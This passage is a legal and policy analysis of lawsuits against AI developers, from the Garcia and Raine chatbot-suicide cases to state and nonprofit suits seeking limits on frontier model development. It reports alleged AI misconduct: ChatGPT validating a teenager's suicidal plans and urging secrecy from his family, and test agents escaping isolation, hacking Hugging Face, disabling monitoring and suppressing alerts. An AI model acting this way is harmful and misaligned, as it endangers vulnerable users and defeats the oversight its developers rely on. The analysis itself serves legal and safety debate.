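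This distinction works well for an age check, which a company can add without changing any conversation, but less well for a chatbot that agrees with whatever a troubled user tells it. The company designed the chatbot to be agreeable, but the user experiences that design only as words, so the plaintiff can call a reply a defect and the company can call it speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech, because the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count, though another company may explain it better.

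The judge also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that the founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google, which declined to release it on safety grounds, that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers, and that Google later supplied computing services their startup couldn't have run without. The judge held that this could amount to aiding and abetting. She contrasted these services with ones open to the general public, so a company that rents out computing power on standard terms would be safer. But a supplier that tailors its services to a developer, knowing the product is defective, might have to pay part of the damages.

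No appeals court reviewed the ruling. On January 7, 2026, the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The judge dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026).

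Each side has since described the ruling in its own favor. Campaigners claim in the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* that the judge "pierced the corporate veil" by keeping the founders in the case. In fact, the judge gave Garcia time to look for evidence that the court had jurisdiction over the founders, and let them object again after 90 days. Defense lawyers writing in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* say the product question remained open. That is true of chatbots in general, but the judge let Garcia's design claims go ahead.

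### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and offered to draft a note (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in California Teen's Suicide* (2025)). Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that ChatGPT urged him to keep his intentions from his family.

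The allegations that matter most for other cases concern OpenAI's own decisions. In 2022 OpenAI had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm. The parents allege that on May 8, 2024, five days before launching the GPT-4o model, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT instead to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation." They say the new instructions also told it not to encourage self-harm. According to the parents, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content in February 2025, and Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. They also accuse OpenAI of cutting GPT-4o's safety testing short to speed up the launch.

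The parents can probably prove what the instructions said more easily than why OpenAI changed them. The parents see the change as an attempt to keep users hooked. OpenAI could answer that a flat refusal leaves a desperate person with nobody to talk to. A jury deciding between these accounts would want to know what OpenAI's tests had shown about how ChatGPT handled such conversations, and OpenAI holds that evidence.

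The Raines have better evidence than most plaintiffs who sued earlier industries. Unlike the lead paint plaintiffs, they know whose product was involved, and they have a dated record of its replies to their son. They still have to show that those replies affected whether he died. In October 2025, OpenAI revealed that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week, according to JURIST. Some of those people will die by suicide regardless of the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI can argue that any particular user was one of them. That argument is weaker where the logs show that ChatGPT helped with a plan than where they show that it failed to detect distress.

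The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards such as age verification for all users (Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI said it was saddened by Adam's death and has filed papers disputing the family's account, according to the law firm article *Can a Company Be Liable for Wrongful Death*. The case is still pending, and no jury has heard it.

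### Thirty-three cases before one judge

In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven newer California suits asked the courts to put their cases and the Raines' before a single judge. Five of the eight cases involved the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four relied partly on California's criminal law against aiding suicide, because breaking a safety law can help prove negligence.

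OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. A judge granted it on February 3, 2026, when there were 12 cases. He also halted all of them and barred new discovery motions until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). The delay fell hardest on the Raines, who had sued first. Handling the cases together spares OpenAI from fighting the same motions in several counties, and it lets the families share the cost of finding out how one model worked, as the opioid plaintiffs did.

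The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases by December 1, 2026. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If Schulman agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims, but they could still try to prove that OpenAI was careless.

Survivors may find it harder to win in court than bereaved families. Several plaintiffs say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. According to Mondaq, a federal judge in New York threw out addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings in December 2025 because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. California courts don't have to follow that ruling, but OpenAI's lawyers can cite it.

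Other suits concern people harmed by ChatGPT users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit is among the coordinated cases. His estate sued separately in federal court, and in April 2026 a judge there refused to dismiss that suit as a duplicate (Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In Canada, British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting.

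OpenAI's defense in such cases resembles the gun makers'. In October 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Congress wrote a similar principle into law for guns, but no such statute protects OpenAI. OpenAI also keeps more control over its product than a gun maker does, because it can monitor conversations and close accounts.

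A stalking victim's suit against OpenAI shows how a company's control over user accounts can count against it in court. She alleges that OpenAI's automated safety system closed her ex-boyfriend's account in August 2025 after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that an employee restored it the next day. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reprints her account. If she is right, OpenAI can hardly claim that it had no warning. But companies that fear having such flags used against them may stop looking for dangerous users, unless courts also penalize them for failing to monitor.

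### Eight states sue on one day

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They used the same lawyers and much of the same text, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

They mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, especially parents, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. They point to the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and to safeguards that users can easily get around. They also cite OpenAI's promises about how it would develop AI, including its largely abandoned nonprofit status and an unfulfilled pledge to put more of its computing power into safety research. In a second set of claims, they accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and failing to check users' ages. Only Iowa added a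 count about testing autonomous agents.

*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes these as mainly consumer protection claims aimed at design and marketing. The states can therefore largely avoid the two hardest questions in the families' cases, which are whether ChatGPT is a product and whether it caused a particular death. They only have to show that OpenAI misled people. States had used the same approach to win their settlement with Meta. Florida had already sued in June, so OpenAI now faces similar claims in nine states' courts.

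A company can obey an order against misleading claims by promising less, which weakens this approach. If OpenAI had never pledged computing power for safety research, the states couldn't accuse it of breaking the pledge. Judge Kessler's tobacco order had a similar limit. The states would need conduct terms like Meta's to change the chatbot itself.

### What the companies changed, and why

Several companies changed their chatbots, or said they would, while these disputes were going on.

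| When | Change | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI's rating as suitable from age 12 ended | Setzer had died, but Garcia had not yet sued |
| August 26, 2025 | OpenAI published plans to improve how it blocks content and to make emergency services easier to reach | The Raines sued the same day |
| By early September 2025 | Meta acted to stop its chatbots discussing self-harm, suicide and romance with teenagers | Reports of chatbots flirting with children; a warning from 44 attorneys general |
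| Autumn 2025 | Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 | The *Garcia* ruling; chatbot bills in seven states |
| By June 2026 | OpenAI offered parental controls | The Raines' suit and others; a warning from California and Delaware |

Character.AI also added parental controls after the first suits. No court had ordered any of these changes, so the companies must have made them for another reason.

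OpenAI announced its plans before any ruling could have influenced them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company published its post on the day the suit was filed, which suggests that OpenAI was worried about public reaction to the death. Meta acted even though neither Garcia nor the Raines had sued it, but the states' child safety case gave it its own reasons to be careful.

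Regulators had more immediate power over OpenAI than any family did. In September 2025, the company needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure its business, WTOP reports. On September 5, the two attorneys general warned OpenAI that its safeguards had not worked. But their warning cited the death of a young Californian, and it came ten days after the Raines had sued over Adam's death.

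Garcia (2025) told the Senate in September about chatbot memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids." The Center for Humane Technology credits cases like hers with the chatbot bills that seven states introduced in 2025, but it has campaigned on the issue and so has an interest in that conclusion. A bill has no legal force until it passes, though companies may change their practices early to prevent one from passing.

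Publicity probably explains these changes best, and the lawsuits generated much of it. The strongest evidence that litigation had a direct effect is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for teenagers. The company gave up a feature many of its users wanted, months after a judge's ruling left it facing a possible trial and before it settled. But it was also under pressure from politicians at the time.

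OpenAI's changes may not have gone far enough. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His parents allege that ChatGPT knew his age and alerted nobody when he asked it on March 30 about ending his life. If so, this happened seven months after OpenAI published its plans.

### What Musk's trial put on the record

The largest courtroom disclosure about OpenAI so far has come from a business dispute. Elon Musk, who cofounded the company, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the company's founding as a nonprofit. He wanted both men removed and more than $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm. The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026, before Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge who later heard the states' case against Meta. On May 18 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (Los Angeles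 Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud*). Musk said he would appeal.

Over three weeks, the two sides showed the jury hundreds of exhibits, including emails, diary entries and text messages. Several witnesses, including former board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to WSOC-TV. That testimony bears on whether OpenAI's directors could rely on what Altman told them but doesn't establish how thoroughly the company tested GPT-4o. Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early on that she didn't want the trial to become a debate about AI's dangers.

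Two weeks after the verdict against Musk, Florida used testimony from his trial in its complaint to portray Altman as choosing speed over safety (LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*). Musk's case therefore helped a later plaintiff, much as the documents from *Cipollone* helped the FDA.

A trial usually makes public only what the lawyers show the jury. Protective orders often keep the rest of the discovery material confidential, as happened in the opioid cases. The Raines' lawyers may obtain OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o but not be free to publish them. If the family settled before trial, as Garcia did, the public might never see the results.

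### Do the chatbot suits affect training?

The orders these families want would change how OpenAI offers ChatGPT, particularly to minors. Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer in two of the October suits, says those cases are further evidence that "the AI arms race must be stopped" (Tech Justice Law (2026)). The Habibs want the remedy closest to a pause, an order restricting children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party has verified that it is safe (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). OpenAI could comply fully with that order and still train a more capable model for adults.

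The suits could still affect how companies build models. A company can add an age check to a finished chatbot, but making a model less likely to agree with users may require more training. The Raines' claim that OpenAI shortened its testing of GPT-4o could matter more. If a jury awarded heavy damages on that claim, other developers would have a reason to test models longer before releasing them.

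Longer testing does not necessarily delay the next model. Suppose a company trains a model for six months, tests it for one month, and starts training the next model as soon as the first is trained. If it tests for three months instead, customers get each model two months later, but the company finishes training each one on the same date. Training slows only if the tests use staff and computers needed for training, the company needs revenue from one model to pay for the next, or it waits for the test results before continuing. A pause advocate would want the company to wait for the results, but neither the Raines nor the Habibs appear to have asked for that.

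Law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, objects that strict liability could discourage companies from deploying AI that does more good than harm, because courts see the injury before them but not the benefits spread across everyone else. Negligence claims partly meet this objection, since a company that took reasonable care wouldn't have to pay damages. But if he is right about deployment, and training continues anyway, the suits would delay useful products without delaying the research that pause advocates fear. A company could also reserve its most capable model for its own researchers, so that there would be no customer conversations to sue over.

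## The Florida and California suits over how AI models are developed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, in a supposedly isolated computer environment. The agents got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

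CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the agents ran on two models, one of them unreleased. The harm came from how OpenAI was developing its models, since no customer had asked a chatbot for anything. Florida, California, eight other states and four nonprofits have since asked courts to restrict that development. Their requests range from safer testing to a freeze on more capable models.

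### Florida's complaint and its return to state court

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, after prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged suicides, helped mass shooters and collected children's data. Uthmeier wants OpenAI to obey the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, stop these practices in Florida and abate a public nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) counts ten claims and reports that he is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

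Uthmeier relied only on state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, but OpenAI moved the case to federal court. In July, Florida called OpenAI's reasons "frivolous" and "preposterous," according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* reports that Judge Aileen Cannon sent the case back to Highlands County because the defendants had clearly failed to meet the requirements for federal jurisdiction.

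Federal judges can assign similar cases to a single judge, as they did with the opioid suits, but only if the cases are in federal court. As long as the states' suits stay in state courts, OpenAI has to face a different judge in each state, and one judge may grant an order that the others refuse.

### The motion to stop new models

On September 28, Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party guardrails and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists his five other requests, which all concern ChatGPT, such as keeping minors in Florida off the app and stopping it from prolonging conversations.

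Uthmeier wrote that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast." In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens' song without going to them.

Uthmeier was referring to the leaders' own warnings, several of which Tom's Hardware repeats. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had said that month that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had written that "broader interventions are required." The week before the motion, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control.

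In the tobacco and asbestos cases, plaintiffs spent years looking for memos to prove that the companies knew about the danger. Uthmeier could quote public statements, which make it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody saw the danger coming. But the statements are weaker evidence of how likely a disaster is, since Christiano was giving his judgment about the future rather than a measurement. Altman had also called for countries to work together on safety, which is different from asking one Florida judge to restrain OpenAI alone.

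The warnings also create a problem for Florida, which accuses OpenAI of concealing serious risks, because the company's leaders had been publicizing the most serious ones. Uthmeier can answer that parents can't judge from a warning about the future of civilization whether ChatGPT is suitable for a child. Still, if plaintiffs can use every warning as evidence, executives may give fewer of them, and asbestos manufacturers kept quiet for much the same reason.

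A temporary injunction normally has to prevent the kind of harm the plaintiff is suing over. Florida sued over a chatbot's effects on Floridians, but its motion for one relies partly on what OpenAI's agents did to other people's computers, including attempted hacks of US government websites, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The best-known incident, at Hugging Face, happened after Florida sued. Uthmeier could amend his complaint to address this.

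The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to court records cited in Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. By then the judge had had it for more than six weeks, which is slow for a temporary measure in an industry where OpenAI had released new models in both March and April.

### California and Iowa sue over testing

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and of letting agents into other people's systems. He says this violates the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. He also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development, training and testing are a public nuisance.

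OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some of the incidents may have been far less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies" about the Hugging Face attack and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety. He does not ask the court to decide whether AI could end civilization. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. A state could make much the same claim against a laboratory that let a chemical leak, and judges are used to such cases, which should help him.

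OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company says it has published detailed reports since the attack and strengthened its safeguards.

This is a poor defense to liability, because other companies' carelessness doesn't excuse OpenAI's, but it is a better argument about the remedy. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and an order against OpenAI alone could send its customers to a competitor with similar problems. Bonta also based part of his case on what OpenAI had reported to him, so a company that discloses less might be harder to sue. Attorneys general could reduce that advantage by demanding the same information from every developer. A coalition of them demanded answers from OpenAI after the July attack, according to the Pennsylvania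 Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

Iowa had raised the issue a month before California. It was one of the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14, mainly over ChatGPT, and Bernard and Hendrix note that it brought a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. The eight states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

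The nonprofits are asking for the most. Four days before California sued, they asked another San Francisco judge to freeze development at five companies, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

| Plaintiff | Companies | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without independent guardrails and approval while the case is pending |
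| Iowa and seven other states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division | No models more capable than each company's current best |
| California | OpenAI | Monitoring systems and secure testing environments |

California asks for the least and probably has the best chance of getting it.

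### Can unsafe testing be a public nuisance?

OpenAI could rely on Rhode Island's lead paint ruling, which limited public nuisance to interference with something the whole community shares, such as a public road. It could then argue that the attack on Hugging Face injured one company and that the other incidents were a collection of private injuries. Bonta could reply that the internet is shared much as a road is. The comparison is imperfect because the computers connected to the internet belong to somebody.

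He may not need it, because the main test in California's statute is how many people are affected, and the agents also reached software repositories and government databases that many people use. He will still need evidence about who was affected, because some of the alleged incidents involved OpenAI's own systems, and an incident confined to the company is hard to describe as a harm to the public.

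Control should be easier to prove than in the lead paint cases, where the manufacturers had sold their pigment decades earlier. OpenAI was running the models itself and chose when to start the tests and how to isolate them, so it controlled the tests even though it could object that it had lost control of the agents. According to the nonprofits' complaint, California law also prevents a company that developed an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

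California doesn't have to wait for widespread injuries, but it has to show that the risk is unreasonable. According to IBTimes UK, the state says the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and people online could outweigh its value to society. That claim is fairly easy to support if better isolation would prevent most intrusions without reducing the benefits of testing.

It is much harder to justify a halt to development this way, because the court would have to weigh the risks of the next model against everything useful it might do. Suppose a witness puts the chance that the model kills all 8 billion people at 1 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths is

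8,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 800,000

which would outweigh almost any commercial benefit. If another witness puts the chance at 1 in 10 million, the expected number is 800. No record of past disasters exists that could tell a judge which witness is right. Past intrusions are good evidence that there will be more intrusions, but they say much less about extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 1 in 4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly," but that was an estimate for AI as a whole, and a judge would need to know how much one company's next model adds.

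OpenAI can also argue that developers find out whether a model is dangerous by testing it. If each reported incident during a test leads to a penalty, developers may run fewer tests or look less carefully at the results. An order to make tests safer would largely avoid this problem.

### What could a judge order?

Courts usually grant a temporary injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money paid later couldn't put right. Uthmeier argues that under Florida's trade practices law he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an order, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win the case. If the judge agrees, Uthmeier may not have to prove that a disaster is likely before trial. Otherwise, Uthmeier's task will be harder, because a loss of control over AI could be irreparable but he would need evidence that it might happen soon.

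His motion also faces a geographical limit. Tom's Hardware points out that an injunction under the Florida law is "effective throughout the state," but OpenAI is based in San Francisco. A Florida judge can keep ChatGPT from children in Florida, but it is less clear that the judge can order OpenAI to stop training models in California. Uthmeier can argue that a model trained in California soon reaches Floridians, but every other state could make the same argument, and then any one of them could stop AI development for the whole country.

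A more modest order would stop OpenAI from offering new models in Florida unless an independent party had approved how it developed them. OpenAI has millions of users there, so it would have a reason to accept the oversight, but it could instead withdraw from the state and keep training models.

California doesn't have this difficulty, because OpenAI is based there. An order against the company would probably still apply if it moved its training to a data center in another state. Federal preemption could weaken both states' cases.

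OpenAI may also claim that the orders violate its right to free speech. A widow suing over the Florida State shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment can't shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Field reports that OpenAI has also argued in the shooting cases that ChatGPT isn't a product. If Florida's courts agreed, Uthmeier's design-defect claim would be weaker, but he could still argue that the company deceived people.

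A free-speech defense would work better against some of the requested orders than others. Florida objects to ChatGPT's use of first-person language, so that part of its motion would restrict the chatbot's words. California's demand for secure testing environments concerns which computers the agents can reach. A freeze is harder to classify. A company could call it a ban on future speech, but the judge in *Garcia* wasn't ready to treat even a finished chatbot's replies as speech, and the public has not yet seen any output from a model still in training.

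An order also has to be clear enough for the company to follow and for a judge to enforce. Under the nonprofits' freeze, someone would have to decide whether a new model is "more capable" than the company's best existing one. That is hard to decide if the existing model scores 80 on a coding test and 60 on a biology test, and the new one scores 75 and 70. A developer may not know the answer until it has trained the model, and by then it may have broken the order. It could also obey the order while running many more copies of its existing model, even though hundreds of agents running at once were part of what made the July attack alarming.

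Florida would leave such decisions to an independent third party. That makes sense because judges aren't engineers, but the court would have to say who the third party is and what it should approve, or it would be creating a regulator with no rules. The eight states do propose alignment with human values as a standard, but researchers have no accepted test for it.

California wants monitoring and secure testing, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). These demands are closer to what courts already supervise. An inspector can check whether test computers are isolated, whether alarms work and whether somebody responds to them. The Meta settlement relies on an auditor with access to internal data, and a monitor checks how Purdue's successor markets opioids.

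According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. An inspector would therefore need records that the agents can't change. OpenAI might have to delay some training while it built a system to keep such records, but California's order would let training continue once the system worked.

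### Why $200,000 is the wrong number to watch

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counts each of 80 incidents once, the penalty is

80 × $2,500 = $200,000 per defendant

Bonta has named two defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, and left open the option of adding others. Together, the two would owe $400,000. Florida values OpenAI in its complaint at more than $850 billion, which is over two million times the $400,000.

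The court could count violations differently. If it treated each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a separate violation, that one attack would cost each defendant $1.75 million. The claim that OpenAI misled the public could lead to a much larger penalty, because the court might count each misleading statement or each person who received it. If a million people each received one misleading promise about safety, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion. The count could also be lower than 80, since a loss of control inside the company may not have broken any law.

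An injunction would oblige OpenAI to test its models differently, whereas a penalty would not, whatever the count. If OpenAI violated the injunction, the court could hold the company in contempt and impose further fines.

Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This could cost the company far more than the penalties, because the amount depends on what it gained. He would have to connect the profits to unsafe testing, which is difficult when the model was never released. He might do better to argue that OpenAI saved money on safeguards or brought other models to market sooner. But if those models lost money, there may be little profit to give up.

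### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice since the Hugging Face attack, both times before Florida asked for an order.

| 2026 | Lawsuits | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida sues over ChatGPT | |
| July | | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| August 18 | | Announces a pause in some training |
| September 25 | | Announces a broader pause |
| September 28 | Florida asks the court to restrict new models | |
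| October 14 | Iowa and seven other states sue | |
| November 12 | Nonprofits sue five developers | |
| November 16 | California sues | |

In August, OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Florida's lawsuit was already under way, but it concerned ChatGPT. The attack a month earlier is a much more likely reason for the pause.

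OpenAI announced the second pause on a Friday, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The pause covered training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. Florida filed its motion the following Monday, so the motion can't have caused the pause. The earlier suit and inquiries by the attorneys general may have made OpenAI more cautious, but the company cited a specific failure in its own systems.

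Pusateri said OpenAI would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place." Under Florida's proposal, an independent third party would also have to approve. Even if that party used the same safety standard as OpenAI, the order would take the final decision away from a company that has a commercial reason to resume.

OpenAI could make its own pause binding by agreeing on terms with Florida and asking the judge to enter them as a consent judgment, as Meta did with the states. Uthmeier has publicly invited Altman to join his request. The terms would have to be more precise than OpenAI's announcement, because a judge can't easily determine whether a company is "confident." They could list the safeguards OpenAI must have, name someone to test those safeguards and specify which models the pause covers.

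OpenAI told Florida that it wants policies for the entire industry, "not just one company." Smith & Wesson's experience suggests that OpenAI's concern about being bound alone is reasonable. A settlement like Meta's would partly address it by having OpenAI accept modest limits now and stricter ones once its competitors were bound too.

Florida can also ask the judge to make the pause binding without OpenAI's consent. A company can't usually end a lawsuit just by stopping the conduct, since it could start again. But a voluntary pause could make a binding one harder to get, because a judge deciding whether an order is urgent may see less need for it while OpenAI isn't training its most capable models.

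Agreements among the companies also carry legal risk. AI users in two states have sued four developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, claiming that the developers' public agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. A company that slows down under a court order would be legally safer than one that does so under a deal with its competitors. Developers that really want to slow down might therefore have some reason to welcome an injunction that covers all of them.

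### What pause advocates can do themselves

In their lawsuit, the nonprofits directly ask a court for a pause. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July attack, which the plaintiffs say OpenAI didn't discover until days later. They argue that the five companies are violating California's public policy favoring safe frontier AI development and its policies against public nuisances and unauthorized computer access. Besides the freeze, they want to stop work on systems that continuously improve themselves without human oversight, according to Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks*.

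Naming all five companies partly answers the complaint that OpenAI is being singled out, and it would stop any of the five from gaining an advantage while the others waited. Developers outside the suit, including those abroad, could continue.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they are entitled to sue. A private group can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if it has lost money or property because of the conduct it is challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from the companies' models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

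A children's safety group that dropped a project to respond to AI incidents would have a fairly good argument. An organization that exists to campaign for a pause would have a harder time, because the companies could say it was just doing its usual work. Such a group should keep records of what it planned to do, what it did instead and what the change cost.

Private plaintiffs had asked for a freeze before. In June 2023, a group of anonymous people sued OpenAI over its use of personal data and asked a federal court to temporarily halt commercial access to its products and their further development. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reports that the halt would have lasted until OpenAI set up safeguards, including an independent council to approve uses of its products. The plaintiffs quoted Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end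 of the world." CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the nonprofits quoted it again in 2026. A judge might take the remark as a joke, because Altman went on to say that there would be great companies in the meantime. OpenAI kept releasing more capable models after the 2023 suit.

A Hawaii resident later filed his own federal suit. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he said he wasn't comfortable leaving such decisions to the president or a Congress that had done nothing to regulate AI.

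An advocate who can't show a personal loss can ask an attorney general to sue. Attorneys general can also subpoena information before they file a case, as Bonta did with OpenAI. In April 2025, more than 50 organizations petitioned him to investigate OpenAI and halt its plan to become a for-profit company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025). Public Citizen had also written to him repeatedly about OpenAI's nonprofit status, according to its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission*. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October. Bonta sued a year later over a different matter, after OpenAI's agents attacked a company.

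That history suggests an attorney general is more likely to act on a specific incident that violates state law than on a general warning. Campaigners could help by collecting public statements about safety, comparing them with incident reports, and finding people in the state who were affected by an incident.

Employees can supply evidence that outsiders can't. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Uthmeier quoted him in the motion. Coxon's opinion may persuade the public, but a message showing that a manager ignored a warning would probably be more useful in court. Bonta has asked anyone with relevant information to contact his office. Advocates can help potential whistleblowers find independent lawyers before they copy or hand over anything, since employees who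 do so improperly could be sued themselves.

Groups that aren't parties to a case can ask to file a brief, as Richard Daynard and others did for former surgeons general in *Cipollone*. For pause advocates, the most useful brief might explain how to write an order that works. For example, a judge could forbid training runs that exceed a stated amount of computing power, which is easier to check than whether a model is "more capable." Developers could still improve their models without exceeding the limit, so the judge would have to let the inspector recommend a lower one later.

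## Whether damages can deter a frontier AI developer

An injunction can tell a developer to stop, but damages only make it more expensive to go on. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion plans to train a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion

The company can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay at most

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

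A precaution that removed the risk would be worth up to $1 trillion to everyone else, but a company that cared only about money wouldn't spend more than $10 billion on it, even if the possible harm were ten times larger.

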